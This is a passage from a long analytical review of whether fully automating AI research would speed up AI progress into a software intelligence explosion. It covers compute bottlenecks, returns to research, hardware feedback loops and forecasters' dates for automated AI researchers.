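[0.5 × *L*^((σ−1)/σ) + 0.5 × *E*^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

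where σ is the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. As σ approaches 1, this becomes Cobb-Douglas. When σ is below 1, a fixed amount of compute puts a ceiling on progress.

At σ = 0.5 the formula simplifies to 1 / (0.5/*L* + 0.5/*E*). If *E* stays at 1 while *L* grows without limit, the term 0.5/*L* shrinks towards zero, so progress can never be more than 1/0.5 = 2 times as fast. At σ = 0.8 the inner exponent is −0.25 and the outer one is −4. The labour term again shrinks towards zero, and the limit is 0.5^(−4) = 16 times as fast.

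| Labour uplift | Speed at σ = 0.5 | Speed at σ = 0.8 | Speed at σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1.33x | 1.39x | 1.41x |
| 10x | 1.8x | 2.7x | 3.2x |
| 100x | 1.98x | 5.3x | 10x |
| 900x | just under 2x | 8.2x | 30x |
| Unlimited | 2x | 16x | no ceiling |

These speeds are for algorithms alone. If algorithms supply two-thirds of progress, a ceiling of 2x on algorithms limits overall progress to 1.67 times its old pace, so at σ = 0.5 no amount of labour could double it. At σ = 0.8 doubling overall progress is possible, but it requires an uplift of 8 to 14 times, compared with 6 to 9 times for doubling algorithmic progress alone. METR's rough figures imply that AI alone raised Anthropic's pace to about 1.7 times the old rate, which is roughly the limit at σ = 0.5. Either labour replaces compute more easily than σ = 0.5 implies, or Anthropic also added experiment compute, or the measurement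 is too high.

### What the data show about substitution

As the first row of the table shows, doubling labour speeds up algorithms by 33% to 41%, depending on the elasticity. Ordinary data are too noisy to detect that difference reliably, which makes the elasticity hard to measure. Different elasticities give very different results only after labour has grown tenfold or more relative to compute.

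Economists have estimated an elasticity of substitution of about 0.7 between labour and capital in US manufacturing, which would cap AI software progress at 5x or 6x if it applied to AI research. Tom Davidson, in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), reports that estimates across the economy imply caps from about 2x to 100x. He thinks they are a poor guide to AI research. Most come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by only about a factor of two, and they measure the effect of more workers, while AI could also supply smarter and faster ones. Estimates over longer periods also tend to find higher elasticities, perhaps because firms eventually reorganise production around whatever is abundant, which automated researchers might do in days.

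Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity for AI companies directly. When compute gets cheaper relative to researchers' pay, companies that can easily substitute compute for researchers should buy much more compute per researcher. Whitfill and Wu looked for this pattern in 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

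Whitfill and Wu got two contradictory estimates of how easily labour can replace compute. When they measured compute in raw operations, the elasticity of substitution was 2.58, which means that labour replaces compute easily and limited compute puts no ceiling on progress. But the largest models grew enormously over those years, so an experiment close to their size needed more and more compute. When Whitfill and Wu instead measured compute by the number of such experiments it could run, the elasticity was −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers contribute nothing without extra experiments.

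Both answers come from the same shift in spending from wages to compute, and the difference is which price is compared with wages. Raw compute was getting cheaper relative to wages, so by that measure companies seem to have been switching to a cheaper substitute. If the price is instead that of near-frontier experiments, which was rising relative to wages, they seem to have been paying more for something they could not do without.

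The data are too weak to decide between the two. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute each year, as OpenAI reportedly did in 2024. This implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that the assumption could make their second estimate badly wrong. Their headcounts also include operations and product staff, and they had to estimate many wages from sources such as job postings.

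The field's longer history is some evidence against a low elasticity of substitution between compute and labour. A comment on Davidson's post estimates that the compute available for AI experiments grew about a hundred-million-fold in 13 years, while the number of people doing frontier research grew at most ten-thousand-fold. If neither could replace the other, labour would have become the bottleneck long ago and companies would have little reason to buy more chips. This argument is weaker for near-frontier experiments, which have not multiplied in the same way. Davidson replies that the world can now run far fewer of them than ten years ago, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. But the leading companies' budgets have also grown, so each company may still be running as many as it used to.

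### What five company researchers expected

The people who run these experiments may have a better sense of the limits than the spending data gives. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. They imagined each employee at their company being replaced by 30 digital copies with the same skills, each thinking 30 times as fast, which would increase research labour 900-fold. In this scenario, compute for experiments and training kept growing at its recent rate, and the company had enough additional compute to run the copies.

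The interviewers first asked each researcher how much sooner a project they had worked on for at least a month would have finished. Then they asked how quickly the company could make progress that would normally take three, ten or thirty years. The answers suggested that AI progress would be 2 to 20 times as fast, though all the researchers were very uncertain. Most said the main constraint was the time experiments take to run. One said compute was already the bottleneck, because there was a backlog of experiments.

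In the table above, a 900-fold uplift gives a speed of just under 2x at σ = 0.5, about 8x at σ = 0.8 and 30x with Cobb-Douglas. The interviews therefore fit almost any elasticity from 0.5 to a little over 0.9. Even this comparison overstates what labour contributes, because thirty copies of a researcher get less done than one researcher working thirty times as fast.

Forethought found the five through its interviewers' professional networks and thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly rapid progress. It interviewed them before AI agents wrote most of the code at any leading company. Still, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* later reached a similar estimate. It estimates that full automation would initially make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020 to 2024, with a median of 8. If algorithms supply two-thirds of progress,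 an 8x speedup in software would make overall progress about 5.7 times as fast.

### Getting more from the same chips

People who expect compute to be the limit argue that AI research depends on experiments, because researchers cannot work out which changes will help just by thinking. Past a certain point, a company gains little from adding researchers to design tests for the same chips. Some experiments also have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Ho and Whitfill observe that even infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models, could not make infinite progress in five minutes.

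When compute is limited, researchers can run smaller experiments. Forethought's interviewees said that the main constraint on small experiments is the time it takes to write the code, so faster coding would let researchers test many more ideas with little compute. Better algorithms help too, because halving the compute needed for a given level of capability allows twice as many experiments at that level. But some methods work only at scale. One researcher suggested that training on human feedback, which improved GPT-3 and GPT-4, might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2. In that case, a company that tested it only on small models could have abandoned one of the field's most useful ideas.

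Choosing experiments better would also save compute. One interviewee thought a few experiments produce most of the value, so researchers with more time to think might find more of them. Another thought that many people already choose well and that noise in the results limits how much anyone could improve. Recent evidence supports the first view, at least for small experiments. In TasteVal, the best model used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human expert. With equal weights, making all experiments that much more efficient would speed up algorithmic progress about 1.5 times.

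Fewer bugs would help less than one might expect, because researchers remove most coding errors in small runs before starting large ones. The gains would be bigger if "bugs" also included experiments that run perfectly but answer a misguided question. One interviewee thought that avoiding such experiments would make research significantly more efficient. Automated researchers could also watch every run constantly and stop failing ones early.

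Some improvements, such as better prompts, better software around a model and specialised fine-tuning, use little compute and hardly need large experiments. One interviewee considered fine-tuning limited more by talent than by chips. Davidson argues that a shortage of compute can prevent rapid progress only if it blocks all such routes. He puts the elasticity between about 0.83 and 1 and expects the exact value to matter little at first. But under his own formula, the value already makes a large difference for a thousandfold increase in labour, which would speed up software progress about 10 times at the low end of that range and 32 times at the high end.

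Running automated researchers takes chips, which can leave fewer for experiments. Forethought's scenario avoided this problem by assuming the company had enough compute for both. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats the compute that runs AI researchers as a separate possible bottleneck, alongside experiment compute, human labour and data. Some models include only one of the two uses of compute. Tadepalli's model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) counts the compute that runs automated researchers but, as he notes, does not cover shortages of compute for experiments.

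Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how much of their research spending goes on people, data, experiments and running AI systems as researchers. Anthropic began reporting how it allocates its compute in September 2026. Such figures would improve the estimates of the weights, but they might not be enough to estimate the elasticity, because companies tend to increase all their research inputs at once. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing what they discover. They also suggest testing how often methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. At the largest scale, each test would need its own frontier training run, which very few organisations can afford.

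## Whether progress would keep accelerating after full automation

When AI takes over all the research at a company, progress should jump once, by an amount that depends on how well labour can replace compute. Later progress depends on a feedback loop. Better software lets the company run more or better AI researchers on the chips it already has, and those researchers improve the software again. The initial jump fades unless the workforce grows faster than new improvements get harder to find. If it does, progress keeps accelerating without new chips, which is called a software intelligence explosion.

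### One turn of the loop

The automated workforce could be huge from the start. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one set of research tests, AI agents used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though the estimate could be off by a factor of ten either way. It also assumes that an AI as good as an expert costs no more to run than today's models.

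That may be too optimistic. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson point out that the first such AI might have to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people.

To illustrate the loop, Eth and Davidson imagine a single AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough ideas to halve the computing power it needs, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. The next halving takes six papers, which two researchers write in three months. The one after that takes 18 papers, which four researchers write in four and a half months. The workforce keeps doubling, but each doubling takes 50% longer than the last.

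Suppose that the second halving takes three papers instead of six, and the third takes four and a half. Two researchers finish the three papers in a month and a half, and four researchers finish the next batch in just over a month. Each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before. If this went on forever, infinitely many doublings would happen within eight months.

Research gets harder in both examples, but progress slows only in the one where the work needed for each doubling triples while the workforce doubles. In the other, the work grows by 50%, less than the workforce does, so progress speeds up.

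### Returns to research

Returns to research, *r*, is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input (all the research done so far). If *r* is 2, doubling cumulative research input makes software four times as efficient.

One doubling of software therefore takes 1/*r* doublings of cumulative research, which multiplies the total by 2^(1/*r*). Because the total grows by the same factor every time, the amount of new research needed does too. Meanwhile the workforce has doubled, which halves the time that any given amount of research takes. Each doubling of software therefore takes

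2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the last. Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1, slows down if it is below 1, and stays steady if it is exactly 1. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes 30 days.

| *r* | Length of each doubling relative to the last | First five doublings, in days | Time to become 32 times as efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 30, 21, 15, 11, 8 | 84 days |
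| 1 | 1 | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 | 150 days |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 30, 40, 54, 73, 98 | 296 days |

If *r* is 2, each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the one before. Measured against the first doubling, their lengths add up to 1 + 0.71 + 0.5 + 0.35 + ... = 1/(1 − 0.71), or about 3.4. In this idealised model, infinitely many doublings would therefore finish within 3.4 times the length of the first, or 102 days. A real company's progress would hit some limit long before then.

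Progress can still be fast for a while if *r* is below 1. At an *r* of 0.7, software becomes 32 times as efficient in under ten months. Forethought very roughly compares this to the current yearly growth in the capacity of the best AI systems, which also comes from new chips and bigger budgets. But the software gain would come when AI could already do all of AI research.

### How Eth and Davidson estimated r

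Nobody can yet measure *r* for automated researchers, but human research should follow the same relationship. If software efficiency and research effort both grow steadily, *r* is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort.

Epoch AI had applied this idea to image recognition, measuring effort by the number of researchers in the field. Between 2012 and 2022, efficiency doubled about every nine months. The central estimate of *r* was 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. For other kinds of software, Epoch's central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for how efficiently reinforcement learning uses data, and 3.5 for programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once.

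Eth and Davidson thought these figures missed some kinds of progress. Improvements after the main training run might raise *r* by up to a factor of two, and new capabilities might raise it by another factor of two. Their best guess for *r* was therefore 1 to 4. They then lowered this range to 0.5 to 2, because human researchers have had more compute every year and the AI researchers in this scenario would not.

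At the bottom of that range, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so progress slows quickly, while at the top each takes 0.71 times as long, so progress speeds up. The data therefore don't show whether *r* is above 1, and the adjustments, which are largely guesses, are big enough to determine the answer on their own.

Later estimates are similar. Chan and colleagues rely mainly on estimates by Ho and Whitfill, whose central values for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. Language models, with a central value of 1.9, are the only area where the 90% interval (1.07 to 3.21) lies entirely above 1.

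### From r to years of progress

In a follow-up for Forethought, Davidson and Thomas Houlden combined *r* with two other uncertain quantities: how much faster software progress becomes at the moment of full automation, and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. For *r* they used a range of 0.4 to 3.6, centred on 1.2. They estimated about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would. The three-year outcome is possible even if *r* is below 1, because a large initial speed-up could deliver that much progress before it faded.

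These percentages are only as reliable as the ranges they are based on. Davidson has conceded in a comment that the estimates of software's limits are especially speculative, and that a much wider range would be fair. A wider range would put more probability on very dramatic explosions.

Chan and colleagues calculate how long the pace of progress would take to increase tenfold if *r* stayed near Ho and Whitfill's central estimates and nothing else slowed progress. They start from today's pace, at which software improvements double training efficiency every 4.5 months, and model each doubling as taking 76% as long as the last. Progress would then be ten times as fast after about 17 months, so what now takes a year would take about five weeks.

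The formula above would give a slower result. Averaging the same estimates gives an *r* of about 1.4, so each doubling should take 82% as long as the last, and the tenfold speedup should take about 23 months. The gap arises because the estimates imply that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. In most models, it makes progress at most twice as fast, because people duplicate each other's work. Eth and Davidson are also among the paper's 22 authors, so its broad agreement with them is not independent support.

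### What weakens the estimates

Research effort is hard to count. Ho and Whitfill used the number of people who had published in each field, which leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose ideas also helped. An incomplete count still gives the right *r* if it grows at the same rate as the true research effort. But suppose software doubles in efficiency every eight months and the number of authors doubles every year, so *r* appears to be 1.5. If the true effort was doubling every six months, *r* is really 0.75, and progress would slow down instead of accelerating.

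Headcount is also becoming a worse measure of effort because it leaves out the work done by coding agents. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months.

A more serious problem is that compute grew throughout the period the data cover, so some of the progress credited to researchers may be due to chips. The Transformer, for instance, brings large gains when training compute is plentiful and fairly small ones when it is not. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if there is enough training compute to use them. In that case, a company that stopped adding chips would eventually stop improving its AI, however good its researchers were.

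On the other hand, researchers may have found methods that suit large scales because they were looking for those. With compute growing several-fold a year, they had little reason to look for ways to get more out of a fixed amount. Automated researchers with no new chips would have a much stronger reason to look for them.

Existing estimates of *r* for AI are also mismatched to the loop, because they use training efficiency, while the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the cost of running a trained model. More efficient training instead produces a more capable model, and it is unclear how many ordinary researchers one excellent researcher is worth.

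*r* must eventually fall to zero, because there is a limit to what a fixed set of chips can do. Forethought sees no good reason for this limit to lie just above the level of the first fully automated researchers. Training them will probably take orders of magnitude more computation than a human brain performs by adulthood, which suggests that training could become much more efficient. This is a decent argument that software could improve a great deal further, but a weaker one that *r* would stay above 1 along the way, since returns could shrink long before the limit.

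### More researchers or better ones

In the standard models, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford. His own model therefore separates progress in efficiency, which is how much research a chip can do on tasks AI already performs, from progress in capability, which is the share of research tasks AI can perform.

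An explosion requires improvements in both efficiency and capability. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people increasingly limit the pace of progress, as in Amdahl's law. If only capability improves, the company has to spread a fixed amount of AI labour over more and more tasks. Each kind of progress has its own version of *r*, and the lower one determines whether growth accelerates. AI never quite automates everything in this model, but the human share of the work can shrink fast enough for progress to keep accelerating.

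Tadepalli pooled four estimates of how quickly AI efficiency grows, measured by the compute needed for a given performance. Together they put efficiency growth at about 1.33 doublings a year, while staff at the leading companies has grown by about 1.24 doublings a year. The ratio is 1.07, barely above the threshold of 1 above which progress would keep accelerating.

His figure for capability is much higher, at 3.45. It comes from METR's time horizons, assuming that AI can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it. Each doubling of the time horizon then automates about 60% of the work left to people. If people were doing 20% of the work, one doubling would leave them 8% and the next about 3%.

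All these inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values. Both conditions held in 49% of them. He warns against treating this as the probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges to span the published evidence. The more robust result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of simulations. An explosion occurred in 85% of the simulations where efficiency progress was in its fastest fifth and in none where it was in its slowest fifth.

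The high figure for capability depends on the assumption that a task's length is what makes it hard for AI. Comparing two research proposals is a short task, but in Baig and colleagues' tests even the best model did barely better than chance, with no clear improvement over time. If work like this can't be automated however long AI's time horizon gets, capability could be the bottleneck after all.

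### Whether the loop can already sustain itself

The loop could also become self-sustaining before full automation. Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index to calculate how strong it would have to be. Raising a model's score by one point takes algorithms about 15% more efficient. Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, which implies an *r* of about 1, so a 15% efficiency gain takes about 15% more research effort. Each one-point improvement must therefore increase research effort by at least 15%, or the next point will come more slowly unless the company hires people or buys chips.

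They estimate the actual figure has been about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI did not clearly benefit engineers. If research productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, as Anthropic's staff reported in their survey, it rose about 9% with each point.

Even this figure is probably too high. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, a fourfold labour uplift only doubles research effort, which works out to about 4% per point. Cotra's estimate of a tenfold uplift by November would give at most 7% per point, because the models had gained more points by then.

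However, these averages could hide a recent rise. Cunningham and colleagues think each point is now worth more than before, noting that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Their calculation suggests that the loop has not been self-sustaining so far, but it does not rule out that this could change soon.

Crossing the threshold might also produce only a temporary "growth spurt". Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI eliminated that process's compute use, total compute would fall only by half. Some improvements also have a low limit. For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

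AI might also get much better at improving algorithms without getting much better at anything else. Cunningham and colleagues consider this narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one, and it would have a much smaller effect on the economy.

### The time each turn takes

In the example with *r* at 2, all the doublings finish within 102 days, but Chan and colleagues note that a single frontier training run can take three months or more. That schedule would be impossible if each improvement required training a new model from scratch. Their calculation allows more time, 17 months, but only because it starts from today's pace. If full automation immediately made software progress eight times as fast, which is Forethought's median estimate, the 17 months would shrink to about two, less than one such training run.

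*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) includes this delay in its model. The usual models treat improvement as continuous, so whenever progress accelerates in them, capability becomes infinite by a definite date. In Ord's model, improvement comes in steps separated by a generation time, the time it takes to go once around the loop. If each loop took three months and successive loops multiplied capability by 2, 4, 16 and 256, capability would rise more than 30,000-fold in a year but would still be finite, because the company would have completed only four loops. Capability can become infinite by a definite date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough for infinitely many loops to fit in before then.

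As Ord acknowledges, probably nobody in the field expects real capabilities to become infinite. His result is more useful for thinking about when extreme acceleration would end, which he expects to happen when the company can't make the loop any shorter. Before then, progress could be faster than exponential, and fast enough to be dangerous.

A company would have several ways to shorten the loop. Training runs last for months partly by choice, and when progress is very fast, a model that takes three months to train may be out of date before it is finished. In an example from Forethought, researchers make training 30 times as efficient, which lets the company train a model in a third of the time with ten times the effective compute. Three such gains would cut a run from 90 days to just over three. But efficiency gains used to shorten runs can't also be used to make models more capable. Eth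 and Davidson therefore expect retraining to delay an explosion, not prevent it.

Some improvements, such as better prompts and brief fine-tuning, need no new training run, so the company can use them within days. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far such methods can go. If they stop producing gains after a few doublings, the company will have to wait for a new model.

### A loop through hardware

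AI could also design better chips to run on and produce more of them. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill distinguish these two feedback loops from the software loop.

Chip research has had higher returns than software research. Forethought gives an *r* of about 7 for computing hardware over its history, and about 5 between 2006 and 2022 for graphics chips, the kind most used for AI. Both may be overestimates. At an *r* of 5, each doubling would take 57% as long as the last. But these figures compare progress with all research spending, including equipment, so adding researchers alone would achieve less.

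The hardware loop would also be much slower to get going. A software improvement can reach all of a company's chips almost at once, while a new chip has to be manufactured and installed, and a new factory takes years to build. Ord describes a model that Ray Solomonoff published in 1985, in which AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. In the model, computer speed becomes infinite after four years. This result depends on factories speeding up as much as the researchers do.

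Hardware would matter most if the feedback loop in software research weakened, because new chips would allow more experiments. Assuming fixed compute is a simplification, since a company with fully automated research would keep buying chips, partly with the money its AI earned. Progress that had begun to slow could therefore pick up again a few years later.

### What experiments could settle

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that the data and assumptions behind the debate are shakier than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to get better evidence.

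Giving human teams randomly chosen amounts of compute would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI agents instead. A company could run identical agents with different amounts of compute, or give the same amount to a group of ten and a group of a thousand. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. Their answers would only be opinions, though, and people have badly misjudged how much AI speeds up their own work.

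In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing the rate of efficiency progress would by itself remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. AI companies could estimate that rate without an experiment, by checking their own records for how much less compute each new model needs to do the same work.

Even a perfect experiment would measure *r* only for today's software. Because returns should eventually fall, a value well below 1 now would be strong evidence against a software intelligence explosion. A value of 2 would show that acceleration could begin, but not how many doublings it would last.

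## When forecasters expect full automation

To predict when an automated AI researcher will arrive, forecasters need a measure that rises as AI takes over more research. They estimate its current level and growth rate, decide what level would count as an automated researcher, and extend the trend to that level.

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published about the simplest example in August 2026. Their calculation estimates when the Automated Coder will arrive by extrapolating coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up software engineers. They subtract one from the uplift to get the gain from AI, and assume that this gain grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, estimated that the current uplift was 2x, that the gain doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder would provide an uplift of 20x. On those estimates, the gain has to rise from 1 to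 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The Automated Coder would then arrive in May 2028.

The forecast date depends heavily on the doubling time. In Anthropic's staff surveys, reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so the gain over 1x doubled about every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview was well above the long-run trend, which would put the Automated Coder in November 2027. Kokotajlo lengthened it again, partly in deference to colleagues. The threshold matters less. Using the median of 32x from the group's full model moves Kokotajlo's date only from May to September 2028.

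The group had previously extrapolated METR's time horizon instead, which works worse because nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would have. Forecasters also disagree about whether each doubling of the horizon should take less time than the last. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* argues that an AI able to keep noticing and fixing its own mistakes could work on a task indefinitely, so beyond some point each doubling becomes easier. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing the single parameter for this effect could move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

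### Dating the Superhuman AI Researcher

On 10 November 2026, days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues released new forecasts for the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) based on several methods.

| Method | Main assumption | Date of SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | AI's taste keeps improving at the recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift per index point | Each point on the capabilities index adds more uplift than the last | July or December 2027 |
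| Anthropic's automation levels | The shares of work at each level keep shifting as they have been | Late 2027 |
| Reported labour uplift | Staff estimates keep growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | A software intelligence explosion happens | Some time in 2027 |
| Full AI Futures Model | AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

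The research taste method extrapolates in a straight line and ignores further acceleration from automation. It still gives an early date because recent progress has been much faster than the historical rate. Whether that date is July or September depends on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in its parameters. The method's weak point is how it defines taste. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, cited early results from P-Zero Research in August in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts, but on tasks with verifiable results. AI has been much worse at choosing between research proposals, so the trend in measurable taste could reach the level of a top researcher while AI's judgment of proposals still lags behind.

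The method based on uplift per index point relies on the fact that a one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index now multiplies uplift by more than it used to. If that factor keeps rising linearly and staff reports of uplift are accurate, SAR arrives in December 2027. If AI gave no meaningful help a year ago, all of today's speedup came within 12 months, which makes the trend steeper and moves the date to July.

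The date you get by extrapolating Anthropic's automation levels depends on the curve you choose. Claude led under 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. A straight line through 1% and 26% reaches 100% in early 2028, while an S-shaped curve through the same points reaches 99% by about June 2027. In a similar extrapolation quoted by Mowshowitz, the writer Benjamin Todd found Claude leading the research by mid-2027 and plausibly close to full automation by the end of that year. But people still supervise the work that Claude leads, so the research would not be fully automated even if Claude led all of it.

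Reported labour uplift gives the latest date. Lifland and colleagues think exponential growth may be too cautious an assumption, but also that staff may overstate how much AI helps them. Davidson's model gives superintelligence in around a year, and therefore a SAR before then, but only if a software intelligence explosion happens. The evidence on returns to research doesn't settle whether one will.

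These methods give fairly similar results, but they are not independent, because most rely on data from Anthropic, including its internal benchmark scores, staff polls and index of automated tasks. In August, Kokotajlo was struck that time horizons, coding uplift and revenue all gave basically the same date for the Automated Coder, which made him slightly more confident. Less than three months later, the group changed its forecasts substantially.

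### Why conditioning moves the date

The AI Futures Model simulates many possible futures, each with different parameter values. To condition it on METR's findings, the forecasters kept only the simulations in which AI progress was about 1.7 times as fast in November 2026, a figure based on their interpretation of METR's assessment of Anthropic.

Few simulations pass this test, since even Kokotajlo's parameters, the most aggressive in the group, gave less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November. Those that pass are unusual in other ways too. In the typical one, AI's research taste already matched that of a median human researcher in September 2026. Automation also keeps speeding up progress in these simulations, an effect the straight-line method leaves out. Half of them reach SAR by February 2027.

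Lifland and colleagues then added a second condition, that AI was making progress 1.2 times as fast in May 2026, which makes the forecast dates later. Going from 1.2x to 1.7x in six months raises the gain from 0.2 to 0.7, doubling it every 3.3 months. The May condition removes simulations that grew faster than this from a lower start. A simulation at only 1.1x in May, for example, would have to double its gain every 2.1 months to reach 1.7x, and growth that fast would also bring SAR sooner.

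Filtering in this way treats the 1.7x estimate as certain, although METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration anywhere from 1.3x to 3x. Suppose the old model was right to give such a large acceleration a 4% chance, and that METR's method would detect it 80% of the time but wrongly report it 10% of the time when the true figure was much lower. In 1,000 cases, there would be 32 correct reports and 96 false ones, so a report like METR's would be right a quarter of the time.

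The forecasters instead concluded that their model had been wrong. They considered several explanations, including poor parameter values and missing parts of the model, but could not reach strong conclusions. This gives reason to doubt the February date, which comes from the same model with the same parameter ranges.

### The group's overall forecast

All of the forecasters now expect SAR to arrive in 2027, and they put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) before 2028 at 35% to 65%, depending on the forecaster. These forecasts are not simply their model's output, and both assume that nobody substantially slows AI development on purpose. The group published quickly because it considered the subject urgent. It warned that the modelling might contain errors, but thought these were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions.

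In their August update, Eli Lifland pushed his dates back to allow for unnoticed mistakes and because he expected data shortages to slow progress somewhat. An earlier model had predicted a slightly stronger milestone than the Automated Coder for December 2028, but he had forecast 2030, which he later thought looked more accurate. Halstead found his model overconfident and cut its chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. He also gave a 25% chance that unknown delays would keep TED-AI at least six months behind the Automated Coder.

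### A simpler model with a later date

Thomas Kwa's model, which METR published in February 2026, has eight parameters where the AI Futures Model has 33, and gives a median date of 2032 for automating 99% of AI R&D. Its main equation is

*S*′ = (*L* / (1 − *f*))^α × *C*^ζ × *S*^(1 − β)

where *S* is the efficiency of algorithms and *S*′ the rate at which it improves, *L* is human labour, *C* is compute, and *f* is the share of research tasks that AI can do. The exponents α and ζ set the returns to labour and compute, and β sets how quickly improvements get harder to find. People work only on the tasks AI can't do, so at 99% automation each of those tasks gets 100 times as much human effort as before. The share *f* rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute (*C* × *S*) grows, and it approaches 100% without ever reaching it.

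A rough version of the calculation shows where 2032 comes from. Suppose AI could do 37.5% of research tasks in January 2026, the middle of Kwa's range. Effective compute grows 13-fold a year, because compute grows 2.6-fold and algorithms become 5 times as efficient. Suppose also that, starting from 50% automation, successive 20-fold increases in effective compute raise it to 73%, 88%, 95%, 98% and 99.3%. Going from 37.5% to 99% then requires effective compute to grow more than four-million-fold, which takes six years. In the full model, automation also speeds up research and compute growth slows after 2029, but these changes partly cancel out.

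Kwa spent about 15 hours on the model and puts little weight on the exact date. He is more confident that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it. In his simulations, they arrive after 2036 only if automation responds slowly to better AI and algorithms quickly become harder to improve. He defines a stall as growth in compute and staff slowing around 2030 while companies find neither a better architecture nor anything new worth scaling up. Many sceptics expect something close to that, so they can accept his model and still reject the date.

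### The disagreement about present uplift

Much of the gap between 2032 and 2027 comes from newer evidence about how much AI already helps researchers. In Kwa's model, Cotra's estimate of a tenfold labour uplift in November 2026 would mean AI could do 90% of research tasks. Starting the rough calculation from there moves 99% automation to about September 2029. But a rise from 37.5% to 90% in ten months is nearly four times as fast as the calculation's original settings allow. If automation continued at that speed, it would reach 99% around August 2027, close to the AI Futures Project's dates. If the present uplift is only 1.3x, the original settings give 2033.

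Before METR's report, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote that he would substantially shorten his timelines if uplift turned out to be much higher than he thought. He guessed that some people at Anthropic would lengthen theirs if it turned out to be much lower.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that the high estimates are implausible. He had earlier used a 7x uplift to explain METR's result. On his assumptions, an uplift that large implies that Anthropic would rather fire 98% of its researchers, or lose 91% of its experiment compute, than give up frontier AI. He doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree to either trade. The compute figure follows from Redwood Research's weights of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute. With those weights, making up for the loss of a 7x uplift would take 7^(0.55/0.45), or about 11, times as much compute.

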